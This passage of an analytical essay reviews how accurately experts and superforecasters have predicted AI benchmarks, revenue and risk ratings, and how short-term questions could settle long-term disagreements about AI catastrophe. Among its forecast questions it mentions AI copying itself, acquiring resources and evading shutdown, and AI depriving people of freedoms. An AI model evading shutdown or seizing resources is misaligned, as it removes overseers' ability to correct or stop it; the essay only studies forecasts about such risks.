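Forecasters in earlier contests on Metaculus and Hypermind also underestimated progress on benchmarks, which makes bad luck less plausible as a full explanation. But MATH and MMLU were in Steinhardt's contest too, so part of this evidence is the same surprise counted twice.

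### Short-term accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The institute had hoped that near-term results would show whose long-term views to trust. This matters because the experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about the distant future. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 (an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years) and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Their forecasts differed most, in percentage points, on AI.

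The correlations between participants' scores on the resolved questions and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants didn't consistently hold either the more worried or the less worried view.

This is stronger evidence against a strong link between accuracy and risk estimates than against a modest one. With 169 people, a correlation must reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, and noise in either measurement pulls it towards zero. If half of the variation in accuracy scores and 30% of the variation in risk estimates were noise, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as about 0.18, and a study of this size would fail to detect it roughly one time in three. The accuracy score also combines questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. Skill at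 forecasting AI alone might better predict someone's view of AI risk, but four related questions can't measure an individual's skill.

The long-term estimates are noisy. In a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023, the institute asked about transformative AI by 2070, which it defined as a year in which world output exceeds 115% of the highest previous level. The median among 23 AI experts was 15%. It also asked for the chance of growth that fast by 2100, without mentioning AI in the definition, and the experts' median was 5%. Any such growth by 2070 would also count by 2100, so the second estimate should be at least as high as the first. The superforecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale, with 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100. Nobody was paid for accuracy, so people may have answered quickly.

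The camps may also have disagreed too little about the near term for accuracy to distinguish them. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. One possible explanation is that people make bolder claims when nobody can check them for decades. Another is that people can agree about benchmarks in 2024 and still sincerely disagree about what very capable AI would do in 2080. The near-zero correlation is consistent with both explanations.

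The institute did find one measure that correlated with beliefs about risk. Participants who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Reciprocal scoring uses this ability as an early sign of good judgment, so the result might support the lower estimates. But people also tend to assume that others think as they do, so participants with unusually high estimates might have been bad at guessing the median whether or not they were right about the risk.

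Four months of argument barely narrowed the gap between the groups, despite the prizes for persuasion. On the question of when AGI would exist, the spread of the superforecasters' estimates shrank by 42%, while the AI experts' spread roughly tripled, although there were only five experts, so one of them changing their mind could have caused that. Participants blamed the format as well as the subject. One described teams of about a dozen people, most of them anonymous, and said feedback could take more than a week, by which time the participant had forgotten their own reasoning. The failure to persuade is therefore weak evidence that the disagreement can't be resolved.

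More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought that outcome much more likely.

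## Have forecasts made since late 2024 been more accurate?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament closed a month before ChatGPT came out. By late 2024, forecasters had seen AI pass several benchmarks years earlier than people had predicted, so they could learn from those mistakes. In a survey about 2025, the median forecasts of benchmark scores were mostly close to the outcomes. But on a similar question a year later, the forecast from LEAP's panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute chose much more carefully, was far too low.

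### Who forecast 2025

AI Digest, a site that explains and demonstrates AI developments, ran the 2025 survey with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and 421 people took part (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The organisers recruited participants through X, a newsletter and their own networks. Some well-known AI researchers shared their forecasts publicly, which may also have brought in their followers.

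The respondents were mostly new to the field and expected rapid change. Epoch AI found that 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, but only about 15% of all respondents had more than five years of it. Half expected machines to beat human workers at every cognitive task by 2030. The researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey had given 2047 as the date, though their definition also covered physical tasks. Three-quarters of AI Digest's respondents gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would have extremely bad consequences, such as human extinction.

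About three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model with much higher scores than its predecessors. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the 413 people on the final leaderboard made their forecasts before the announcement and the other 275 made theirs after it. Answering late was an advantage. The project's Daniel Kokotajlo came 8th among those who answered before the announcement but 41st overall, so 33 of the 40 people ahead of him had answered after it.

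### Five benchmarks

Respondents forecast the best score on each of five benchmarks by the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Subject | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | AI research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
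| FrontierMath | Research-level mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Epoch AI judged the median forecasts basically right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, fairly close for OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified, and clearly too low for Cybench. At the time, it thought the best OSWorld score was 66.3%. It later corrected that score to 72.6%, which means the OSWorld median was almost 13 points too low.

These forecasts were much more accurate than predicting no change. On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecasts missed by an average of 10 points and predicting no change missed by 40, so the skill score is 75%. If the no-change prediction instead uses the scores OpenAI reported for o3 on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, it misses by 30 points and the skill score falls to 67%.

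It is harder to say whether the forecasters beat a trend line, because there is so little data that moving one date by two months changes the answer. For OSWorld, the survey page listed a best score of 12.24% in April 2024 and 24.5% at the end of that year. An S-curve through those two points gives about 54% for the end of 2025, which is less accurate than the median forecast of 60%. But if the second score dates from October rather than December, the same method gives 70%, which is more accurate than the median.

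### A lucky median

The overall median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was almost exactly right, but it is less impressive than it looks because it combined one group of forecasts that was far too low with another that was somewhat too high. Before o3, when the best score was 2%, respondents' median was about 30 points below the eventual outcome. After OpenAI reported 24% for o3, the median among later respondents was about 10 points too high.

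Other people who had seen o3's result also expected too much. In February 2025, Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median of 65.7% from 15 forecasters, and the outcome was well below their lower quartile of 52%. Epoch AI's reviewer had expected a score clearly above 50% and thought even 75% was reasonable. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could solve both kinds would score about 75%. That reasoning failed partly because the levels didn't match how difficult the problems were for AI. For example, models could sometimes guess the answer to a hard problem with an informal argument.

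The 24% also came from OpenAI's own test of o3, while the outcome came from Epoch AI's tests, in which o3 scored at most 18.7%. Respondents who extrapolated from 24% therefore started about five points too high. The benchmark's faulty problems, which Epoch AI corrected only in 2026, may also have lowered the score.

The RE-Bench result is also less certain than it appears in the table. The question was about all seven tasks, but the outcome of 1.13 is Gemini 3 Pro's score on five of them. Nobody had published scores for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, either of which might have done better. Some respondents forecast scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on the seven tasks, probably because they hadn't considered that there was a maximum.

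### Why Cybench was too low and SWE-bench too high

A few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts, and Epoch AI sees two likely reasons for the error. Some didn't extrapolate from earlier scores. They argued that the tasks were hard, without making clear how they got from that to a particular number. Others thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would suggest that their models were dangerous. This was relevant because the question was about published scores, but they gave it too much weight.

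A third reason was an outdated starting score. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the best Cybench result was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a 27-point gain. Adding that to 45% gives 72%, so the outdated starting score could account for about half of the 20-point error.

Respondents expected companies to optimise their models for SWE-bench Verified because they regularly used it in product announcements. They also knew that scores often climb quickly through the middle of an S-curve. Epoch AI thought these arguments were sound and was puzzled that the best score stopped at 81%. It doubted that faulty problems were the cause, because estimates at the time put the error rate at 5% to 10%. OpenAI's later audit found a higher rate, which makes that explanation more plausible. The medians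 for the two benchmarks missed in opposite directions, partly because the starting score for the other benchmark was too low and SWE-bench Verified probably had a lower ceiling than people thought.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained it. That is much better than the earlier Metaculus forecasts, whose ranges were far too narrow, but it is still only weak evidence of good calibration. All the ranges for a given benchmark were checked against the same outcome, so hundreds of ranges amount to only five tests. Also, fewer than half of the respondents gave ranges.

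### OpenAI's risk levels

OpenAI rates how dangerous its models could be without safeguards. The framework it used in 2024 had four levels, from low to critical, in each of four areas. Respondents gave the probability that OpenAI would report a higher level by the end of 2025:

| Area | Level required | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Medium | 65% | Yes |
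| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | High | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | High | 40% | No result |

The median forecasts on the three resolved questions have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Most of the error comes from the chemical and biological question. A model could meet OpenAI's definition of "high" either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a known one. Many respondents argued that the first was unlikely, which Epoch AI thinks was correct, but they underestimated how much models would help people with basic training.

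It is debatable whether that question should have resolved at all. OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025 and dropped persuasion as a category. In May, Binksmith and colleagues wrote that the chemical and biological question would resolve as ambiguous, because the new framework tracked those risks differently. Epoch AI's final results still list it as "yes", because GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old definition. Counting the question as ambiguous would have given the group a fairly good average Brier score of 0.14, instead of one no better than a coin toss.

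### Revenue and public concern

Respondents made their largest error on the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

The survey again gave an outdated baseline. It put the three companies' combined revenue at $4.7 billion, using OpenAI's figure from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI doubts that many respondents confused annualised revenue with total revenue for the year. It concludes that forecasts were too low mainly because revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents had assumed it would double or triple.

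Yet the survey page already contained evidence of very fast growth. It gave OpenAI's annualised revenue as $1.6 billion in December 2023 and $3.6 billion in August 2024. At the same rate of growth, OpenAI would reach about $18 billion by December 2025. For Anthropic, the page gave $0.1 billion in September 2023 and a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024, a pace that leads to about $6 billion a year later. Adding xAI's $0.1 billion, without any growth, gives a total of about $25 billion:

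| Method | Forecast for the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| No change from the figure shown | $4.7 billion |
| Median respondent | $16 billion |
| Median respondent's growth rate, from the corrected baseline | $22 billion |
| Each company's growth continues | $25 billion |
| Outcome | $30.4 billion |

The outdated baseline accounts for about 40% of the median's error. The trend rule would have removed about 60% of the error, even without corrected data. The rule is a reconstruction made with hindsight, and respondents had a reasonable argument against it, since small companies rarely keep growing tenfold every 15 months. But the result casts doubt on Epoch AI's suggestion that people did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate, since they had usable data for revenue and extending it would have improved on their median.

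The question about public concern had the opposite result. Gallup, a polling company, asks Americans each month what they consider the most important problem facing the country. In 2024, about 0.45% of answers concerned advances in computers and technology. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, but the outcome was about 0.6%, so a forecast of no change would have been much more accurate. Some of the people who forecast 5% or more expected job losses and safety worries to cause a surge in concern. Epoch AI suspects that many others simply chose a round number such as 1% or 2%. At such low levels, rounding up can more than double a forecast, as in the surveys about very small risks.

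### One forecaster's review of her own record

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, made her forecasts on 13 December 2024, a week before o3 was announced, and finished third. She found in her own review that she had expected too much progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3 soon raised the best score from about 2% to 24%. She also somewhat overestimated public concern. She forecast about $17 billion in revenue, little more than half the actual figure.

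She misread the revenue question as asking for total revenue for the year, which turned out to be close to $17 billion. She noticed the misreading first, and only later realised that it hadn't affected her forecast, because she had multiplied the survey's baseline by a growth rate. Applying the same growth rate to Epoch AI's corrected baseline would have given her about $24 billion. Without her account of how she reached the number, it would have been easy to conclude, wrongly, that she needed to read questions more carefully.

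Her results are the opposite of the common view that forecasters underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate AI's usefulness. They also show that an aggregate forecast can hide individual errors. The median respondent was too low on Cybench and OSWorld, while one of the best forecasters in the survey was too high on nearly every benchmark.

Cotra's median forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index at the end of 2026 was 169. The best score when she wrote was 154, and the index was rising by 15.5 points a year, so her forecast almost exactly matched the trend. GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 by mid-September. Her median for METR's 50% time horizon was 24 hours. As she recognised, METR can't yet reliably measure a time horizon that long.

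Her revenue forecast for 2026 is inconsistent. She gives a median of $110 billion and describes it as roughly a fivefold increase, which is her best guess for growth in 2025. But $110 billion is only 3.6 times her starting figure of $30.5 billion, and a fivefold increase would give about $153 billion. Anyone scoring the forecast will have to treat $110 billion as her belief, even though her reasoning implies a higher number.

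AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran another survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. It again covered benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion, and added "uplift", or how much AI speeds up people's work. Its forecasts cover all of 2026, so their final accuracy can't be known until the year ends.

### LEAP's first outcomes

LEAP's forecasts have so far been too low on several AI benchmarks. In its fourth survey, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, panellists forecast the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected. Because the question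 counts the best score on any version of the problem set, the final result cannot be lower than 33%.

The institute concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress. That is probably right, but the score is based on only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out under the institute's post, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. When the survey opened, each of the four leading models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three. A forecast of 14% therefore meant the best model would go from one solved problem to two.

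Chance can affect scores a good deal with so few problems. A model that can solve 20% of problems at this level would solve at least five out of 15 about 16% of the time. If it tried four different sets of 15, it would do so on at least one of them about half the time. The question was about the best score on any set, which could come from an unusually easy set or a lucky attempt, so forecasters should have predicted a higher score than they expected on a typical set. The experts may have underestimated AI progress, this effect, or both.

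The quarter of superforecasters with the highest forecasts were more accurate than the rest, giving at least 60% for 2030. If they also turn out to be more accurate on other questions, the panel's median may leave out useful information.

LEAP's earlier FrontierMath question shows a similar error. In 2025, the median expert in Murphy and colleagues' panel forecast a score of 75% on Tiers 1–3 by the end of 2030. GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of the harder Tier 4 in September 2026, so the best models have very likely passed 75% on the easier tiers too, about four years early. The comparison is slightly unfair to the panel, because the forecast was for a version of the benchmark with many faulty answers, and even Epoch AI didn't know how many. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* used an error rate of 10% as a cautious assumption, when Epoch AI knew of uncorrected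 errors in only 2% of problems. Epoch AI later changed or removed 42% of the problems in the full benchmark.

### The time horizon at the end of 2026

In LEAP's eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panellists forecast the longest METR 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. This exceeded the public's median before the survey closed and was less than half an hour below the other two.

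The choice of trend line doesn't explain the panel's caution. If the 80% horizon grew from 1.5 hours at METR's doubling times for the 50% horizon (196, 131 or 89 days), it would reach 3.7, 5.8 or 10.9 hours by the end of 2026. All three medians were below even the lowest of these figures. The panel's rationales might explain why, but a forecaster who accepted the trend would have needed a reason to expect it to slow immediately.

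The same survey asked when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median answers were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Going from the experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours at the end of 2030 implies a doubling time of more than three years, compared with less than seven months in METR's slowest estimate. The two medians may come from different people, so no single expert necessarily believed this. But so large a gap suggests that many experts either expected a severe slowdown or didn't use the trend to calculate a date.

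The institute doesn't appear to have published an accuracy score for LEAP as a whole. It may be highlighting LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's time horizon because the results were striking, and many less newsworthy forecasts may have been accurate. So these cases show that the panel made some large errors, but not how often.

### Grading a scenario by its pace

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might become superhuman by the end of 2027. Because the scenario has no probabilities to score, the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the speed of real progress with the speed in the scenario. A pace of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast.

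The overall result was about 0.65, with large differences between measures:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon on coding tasks | A central path from the group's model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |

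This method puts errors in different units on one scale. Missing by seven points on SWE-bench Verified is hard to compare with missing by $14 billion of revenue, but both can be expressed as months ahead or behind. The result can also be used to revise the rest of the scenario. At a pace of 0.65, the change from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group moves this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

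The overall number depends heavily on how the group combines its results. It averages by category, which gives 0.58 to 0.66. Averaging the 15 individual predictions would give 0.75, and their median is 0.84. The group averages by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considers less informative about AI progress than measures of capability. That reason is sensible, but the group chose the weights itself and published them together with the result, so readers can't rule out that an equally sensible choice would have shown progress much closer to the predicted schedule.

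It can also be unclear what the scenario predicted. The published graph of time horizons contained an error and showed faster growth than the group's own model implied. Time horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph, but 1.04 times the pace implied by the model. The speed-up of AI research was behind schedule mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of what the speed-up was in early 2025, not because it had grown too slowly since then. And the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, whose faulty tests made it hard to score above about 84%, so slow progress there may reflect the benchmark's flaws more than the pace of AI progress.

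The group considers most of its qualitative predictions on schedule, but some were easy. For example, it admits that its account of how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when it published the scenario. A scenario is also usually only one of many paths that its writers consider possible. A poor match would show that they were wrong if they had given the scenario an 80% chance, but not if they had given it 10%. A grade for pace doesn't account for that probability, so it complements probability forecasts but can't replace them.

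### Respondents, deadlines and timing

Recent errors have depended on the type of question. Forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue and, if the disputed resolution stands, how high OpenAI would rate chemical and biological risks. They overestimated public concern. Benchmark forecasts erred in both directions in AI Digest's survey, but they were consistently too low in the LEAP cases that have attracted attention, as they had been in the 2022 tournament. Prieto found the opposite of the revenue error on Metaculus, where forecasters slightly overestimated economic indicators, perhaps by chance. Those indicators included the weight of IT in a share index, and that weight can fall even while AI companies grow quickly.

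A comparison within AI Digest's survey doesn't support the most obvious explanation for its better results, which is that it attracted people who expected fast progress in a period when progress was fast. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was well within chance. This suggests that believing in short timelines doesn't by itself make someone good at predicting next year's scores. However, nearly all respondents expected human-level AI by 2040, whereas LEAP's experts had a median of 2050 for AGI, so the comparison can't show how real sceptics would have done.

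Longer deadlines explain little. LEAP's forecast of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro was for about a year ahead, like AI Digest's forecasts, and its time-horizon forecast was for about eight months ahead. Both LEAP forecasts began to look wrong within weeks.

The timing of a survey probably matters more. If AI Digest had closed its survey before OpenAI announced o3, its FrontierMath median would have been about 30 points too low, and the survey would have looked much like LEAP's. But it stayed open, and two-thirds of the people on its leaderboard saw the new result before they answered. LEAP's fourth survey ended just before GPT-5.2's score became known, and its eighth was mostly over when METR published its result for Mythos. In each case, people who answered before a jump didn't expect one so soon. Those who answered after the o3 announcement raised their forecasts, and on FrontierMath they raised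 them too far.

Outdated baselines made some of AI Digest's errors worse, so they can't explain why it did better overall. The clearest way to separate these explanations would be to give both groups the same questions and starting values in the same week. If LEAP's experts still gave much lower forecasts, the difference would come from who was forecasting.

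## Which short-term questions bear on long-term disagreements about AI?

Two people can forecast next year's benchmark scores equally well and still disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk, so we may learn little about the risk by waiting to see who scores better. A short-term question can still help if people say in advance how each answer would change their long-term belief.

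### The value of an answer

Suppose a forecaster gives a long-term event a probability p and will eventually receive a Brier score for it. If she learns nothing more, her expected score is p(1 − p). Now suppose she will first learn the answer to a short-term question and revise her belief to q. Her expected score will then be q(1 − q), but she doesn't know q yet. She does know that q should average p over the possible answers, because if she expected to become more worried, she should already be more worried today. The expected improvement is therefore

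p(1 − p) − average of q(1 − q) = average of q² − p² = variance of q

This variance is the question's diagnostic value. For a yes-or-no question, it is

diagnostic value = c(a − p)² + (1 − c)(b − p)²

Here c is the chance of "yes", a is her belief after "yes", and b is her belief after "no". The table gives four invented questions for someone who starts with a 10% belief in the long-term event:

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Belief after "yes" | Belief after "no" | Diagnostic value |
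|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a particular warning sign appear? | 20% | 30% | 5% | 0.010 |
| Will a benchmark score pass the trend line? | 50% | 11% | 9% | 0.0001 |
| Will a trend break, if a break would be alarming? | 10% | 37% | 7% | 0.008 |
| Will a trend break, if a break would mean little? | 10% | 12% | 9.8% | 0.00004 |

The warning sign is worth 100 times as much as the benchmark question, even though the answer to the benchmark question is more uncertain. Learning whether the long-term event will happen would be worth p(1 − p) = 0.09, and no question could be worth more than that. The warning sign is worth 11% of this maximum and the benchmark question 0.1%.

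Dafoe's test, described earlier, is how closely an indicator tracks the event it stands for. A question's diagnostic value also depends on how likely each answer is. If the alarming break in the trend had a 1% chance instead of 10%, and would still raise the belief to 37%, the question's value would be only 0.0007.

The formula also shows when a trend question is worth asking. Someone who just extends the trend line will answer the third question correctly nine times in ten, so it may be a poor way to find good forecasters. But it is worth nearly as much as the warning sign, because the unlikely answer would change her mind. A threshold on the trend line itself mostly separates slightly good years from slightly bad ones. A question usually reveals more about the long-term event if its threshold is set where people would start to say that something had changed.

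### A search for questions that would change minds

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports an attempt to find real questions with high diagnostic value. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

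The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the 2022 tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a forum and in one-on-one video calls. In the calls, each person had to summarise the other's view before the two looked for questions that might change their minds.

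An ideal question would show that the whole disagreement was about the near future. Rosenberg and colleagues give an invented example in which Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would put it at 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and at less than 1% if it didn't. Their disagreement comes almost entirely from how likely they think that growth is, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%.

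The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, then developed four questions for forecasts of about an hour. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and the probability of a catastrophe if the answer was "yes". The organisers used those two numbers and each participant's current probability of a catastrophe to calculate the probability if the answer was "no".

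Nothing in the real list came close to the ideal. The table gives some of the questions for 2030, with the value of each to the median member of each group, as a share of the value of knowing whether AI will cause a catastrophe:

| Question | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Will at least three of five named AI alignment researchers say that their estimate of the risk has halved? | 2.43% | 0% |
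| Will two major powers be officially at war with each other for at least a year? | 2.04% | 0% |
| Will METR or a similar group find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown? | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Will the median superforecaster give at least a 5% chance of extinction from AI by 2100? | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Will top superforecasters be over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100? | 0% | 0.45% |
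| Will the US economy grow by at least 4% a year on average? | 0% | 0% |

Each group would learn most from a change of mind among people it already trusted. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because such a change would imply surprising new evidence. If so, the question can signal that this evidence exists but can't identify it, and someone would still have to ask the alignment researchers what would make them halve their estimates.

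Questions about AI's general progress scored poorly. Both groups thought a question about AI coding would probably resolve "yes" (medians of 65% and 70%), but it was worth 0.48% to the median concerned participant and nothing to the median sceptic. A question about 4% economic growth was worth nothing to either. Some participants pointed out that the US had grown that fast in the late 1990s, and others couldn't tell whether growth caused by AI would be a good or bad sign.

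Rosenberg and colleagues base these shares on the logarithmic score rather than the Brier score because they think a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. The choice matters mainly for sceptics. A concerned participant might start at 25% and consider a question with a 20% chance of "yes", where "yes" would lower the belief to 6.2% and "no" would raise it to 29.7%. This question captures about 5% of the maximum under either score. For a sceptic who starts at 1% and would move to 3.37% or 0.41%, the share is about 9.5% under the logarithmic score but 1.4% under the Brier score.

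Those two examples match the typical participant's best question, so for at least half the people in each group, some question was worth 5% to 10% of certainty. This probably overstates what they will learn, because each person's best question is the highest of more than 30 rough estimates, and the highest is likely to be an overestimate. The METR question shows how rough the estimates were. The organisers asked it twice in nearly the same words, and its value to the median sceptic was 0.05% in the ten-minute version and 0.90% in the longer one.

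### How one question would narrow the gap

The METR question was the best of all at bringing the two camps together. In one version or the other, it was the most effective question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The next best was the most effective for only seven. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with a middling pair, whom they call Blake and Yael:

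| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Belief if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Belief if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake and Yael will disagree more if METR finds these abilities and less if it doesn't, because Yael will then be less worried. To calculate an expected gap, Rosenberg and colleagues use a compromise between the pair's probabilities, about 22%, and report that the gap shrinks by 5.35%, to 21.48 points. Applying the 22% to the gaps in the table gives about 21.7 points, so the gap may shrink by closer to 1.0 points than 1.2. The percentage comes from their logarithmic measure, which may explain the difference.

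Given her 31.5% chance of "yes", Yael should expect the gap to stay the same on average. The two possible gaps average 22.7 points, the same as today, because her average belief after the answer must equal her current belief. With Blake's 15% chance of "yes", the gap would shrink by an average of 1.8 points. The question is expected to bring them together only to the extent that Yael has overestimated the chance of "yes".

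This also explains how a question can be valuable to one group and still widen the disagreement between the groups. The median concerned participant put the chance that the alignment researchers would halve their estimates at 20%, while the median sceptic put it at 3%. If the sceptics are right, the answer will probably be "no", which would make the concerned group more worried and leave the sceptics' views unchanged.

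After the discussions, the concerned group's median had fallen only from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen only from 0.10% to 0.12%. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason the disagreement persisted, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Ending without agreement is not unusual for such projects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents, about 34% reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

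A better explanation is that the two groups disagree mostly about what happens after 2030. The sceptics gave a median chance of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the median year in which they expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. They gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

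The sceptics' low starting point also limits how far any question is likely to move them. Someone who starts at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, because their average forecast across the possible answers would then be above 0.1%.

### Asking experts for the indicators

In that study, people looked for good questions while arguing about the answers. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested a more systematic method in *Conditional Trees* (2024). They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The long-term question was whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100.

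Interviewees first gave a probability for that event. They then named developments that they thought were at least 10% likely and would change that probability substantially, usually at three successive dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. At each step they gave the probability of extinction if that development and the ones before it occurred. The result is a tree in which each branch leads to a revised probability. Interviewees could win $1,000 if one of the most valuable questions came from their interview.

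A team turned the suggestions into 75 questions. It compared several ways of writing each one, looked for cases where it might resolve wrongly, and adjusted thresholds that made one answer almost certain. Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question, roughly estimating its value, while five colleagues stood in for the experts. The most promising questions went into a longer survey, along with a few chosen for other reasons, including two picked at random from the bottom half as a check. The same superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question, and 11 experts answered a random selection.

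McCaslin and colleagues compared the questions from the interviews with ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 interview questions were more valuable to the superforecasters than all ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as valuable as the platform questions (p = 0.025). Among those resolving later, they were eleven times as valuable, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

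The best question, which asked whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths and meet an ineffectual response, captured 6.3% of the maximum value. The second-best, at 3.6%, asked whether AI systems would deprive many people of basic freedoms by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. A question about revenue from deep learning came third, at 1.7%, so questions about quantities that people can track can be informative. The best platform question captured 0.28%.

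The comparison doesn't show that the interviews caused the improvement. The superforecasters' own quick ratings had helped select the final interview questions, whereas the platform questions were chosen for their popularity. Filtering a large number of platform questions by value might have closed some of the gap. Platform users also mostly forecast questions that interest them, without trying to learn about extinction.

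With only seven or eight superforecasters rating each question, one person can also decide the ranking. McCaslin and colleagues say that much of the score for the question about basic freedoms came from one very positive opinion, and that every question had at least one respondent who would learn little or nothing from it. The quick filter was unreliable too, since a question chosen at random from the bottom half got the second-highest score from the experts. The method is also expensive, so McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews and only one or two questions from each.

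### Will people change their minds as they said?

Every diagnostic value above depends on people's predictions of their own future beliefs, and nobody has yet compared these predictions with what people believe once they learn the answer. McCaslin and colleagues suggest following up as questions resolve in 2030.

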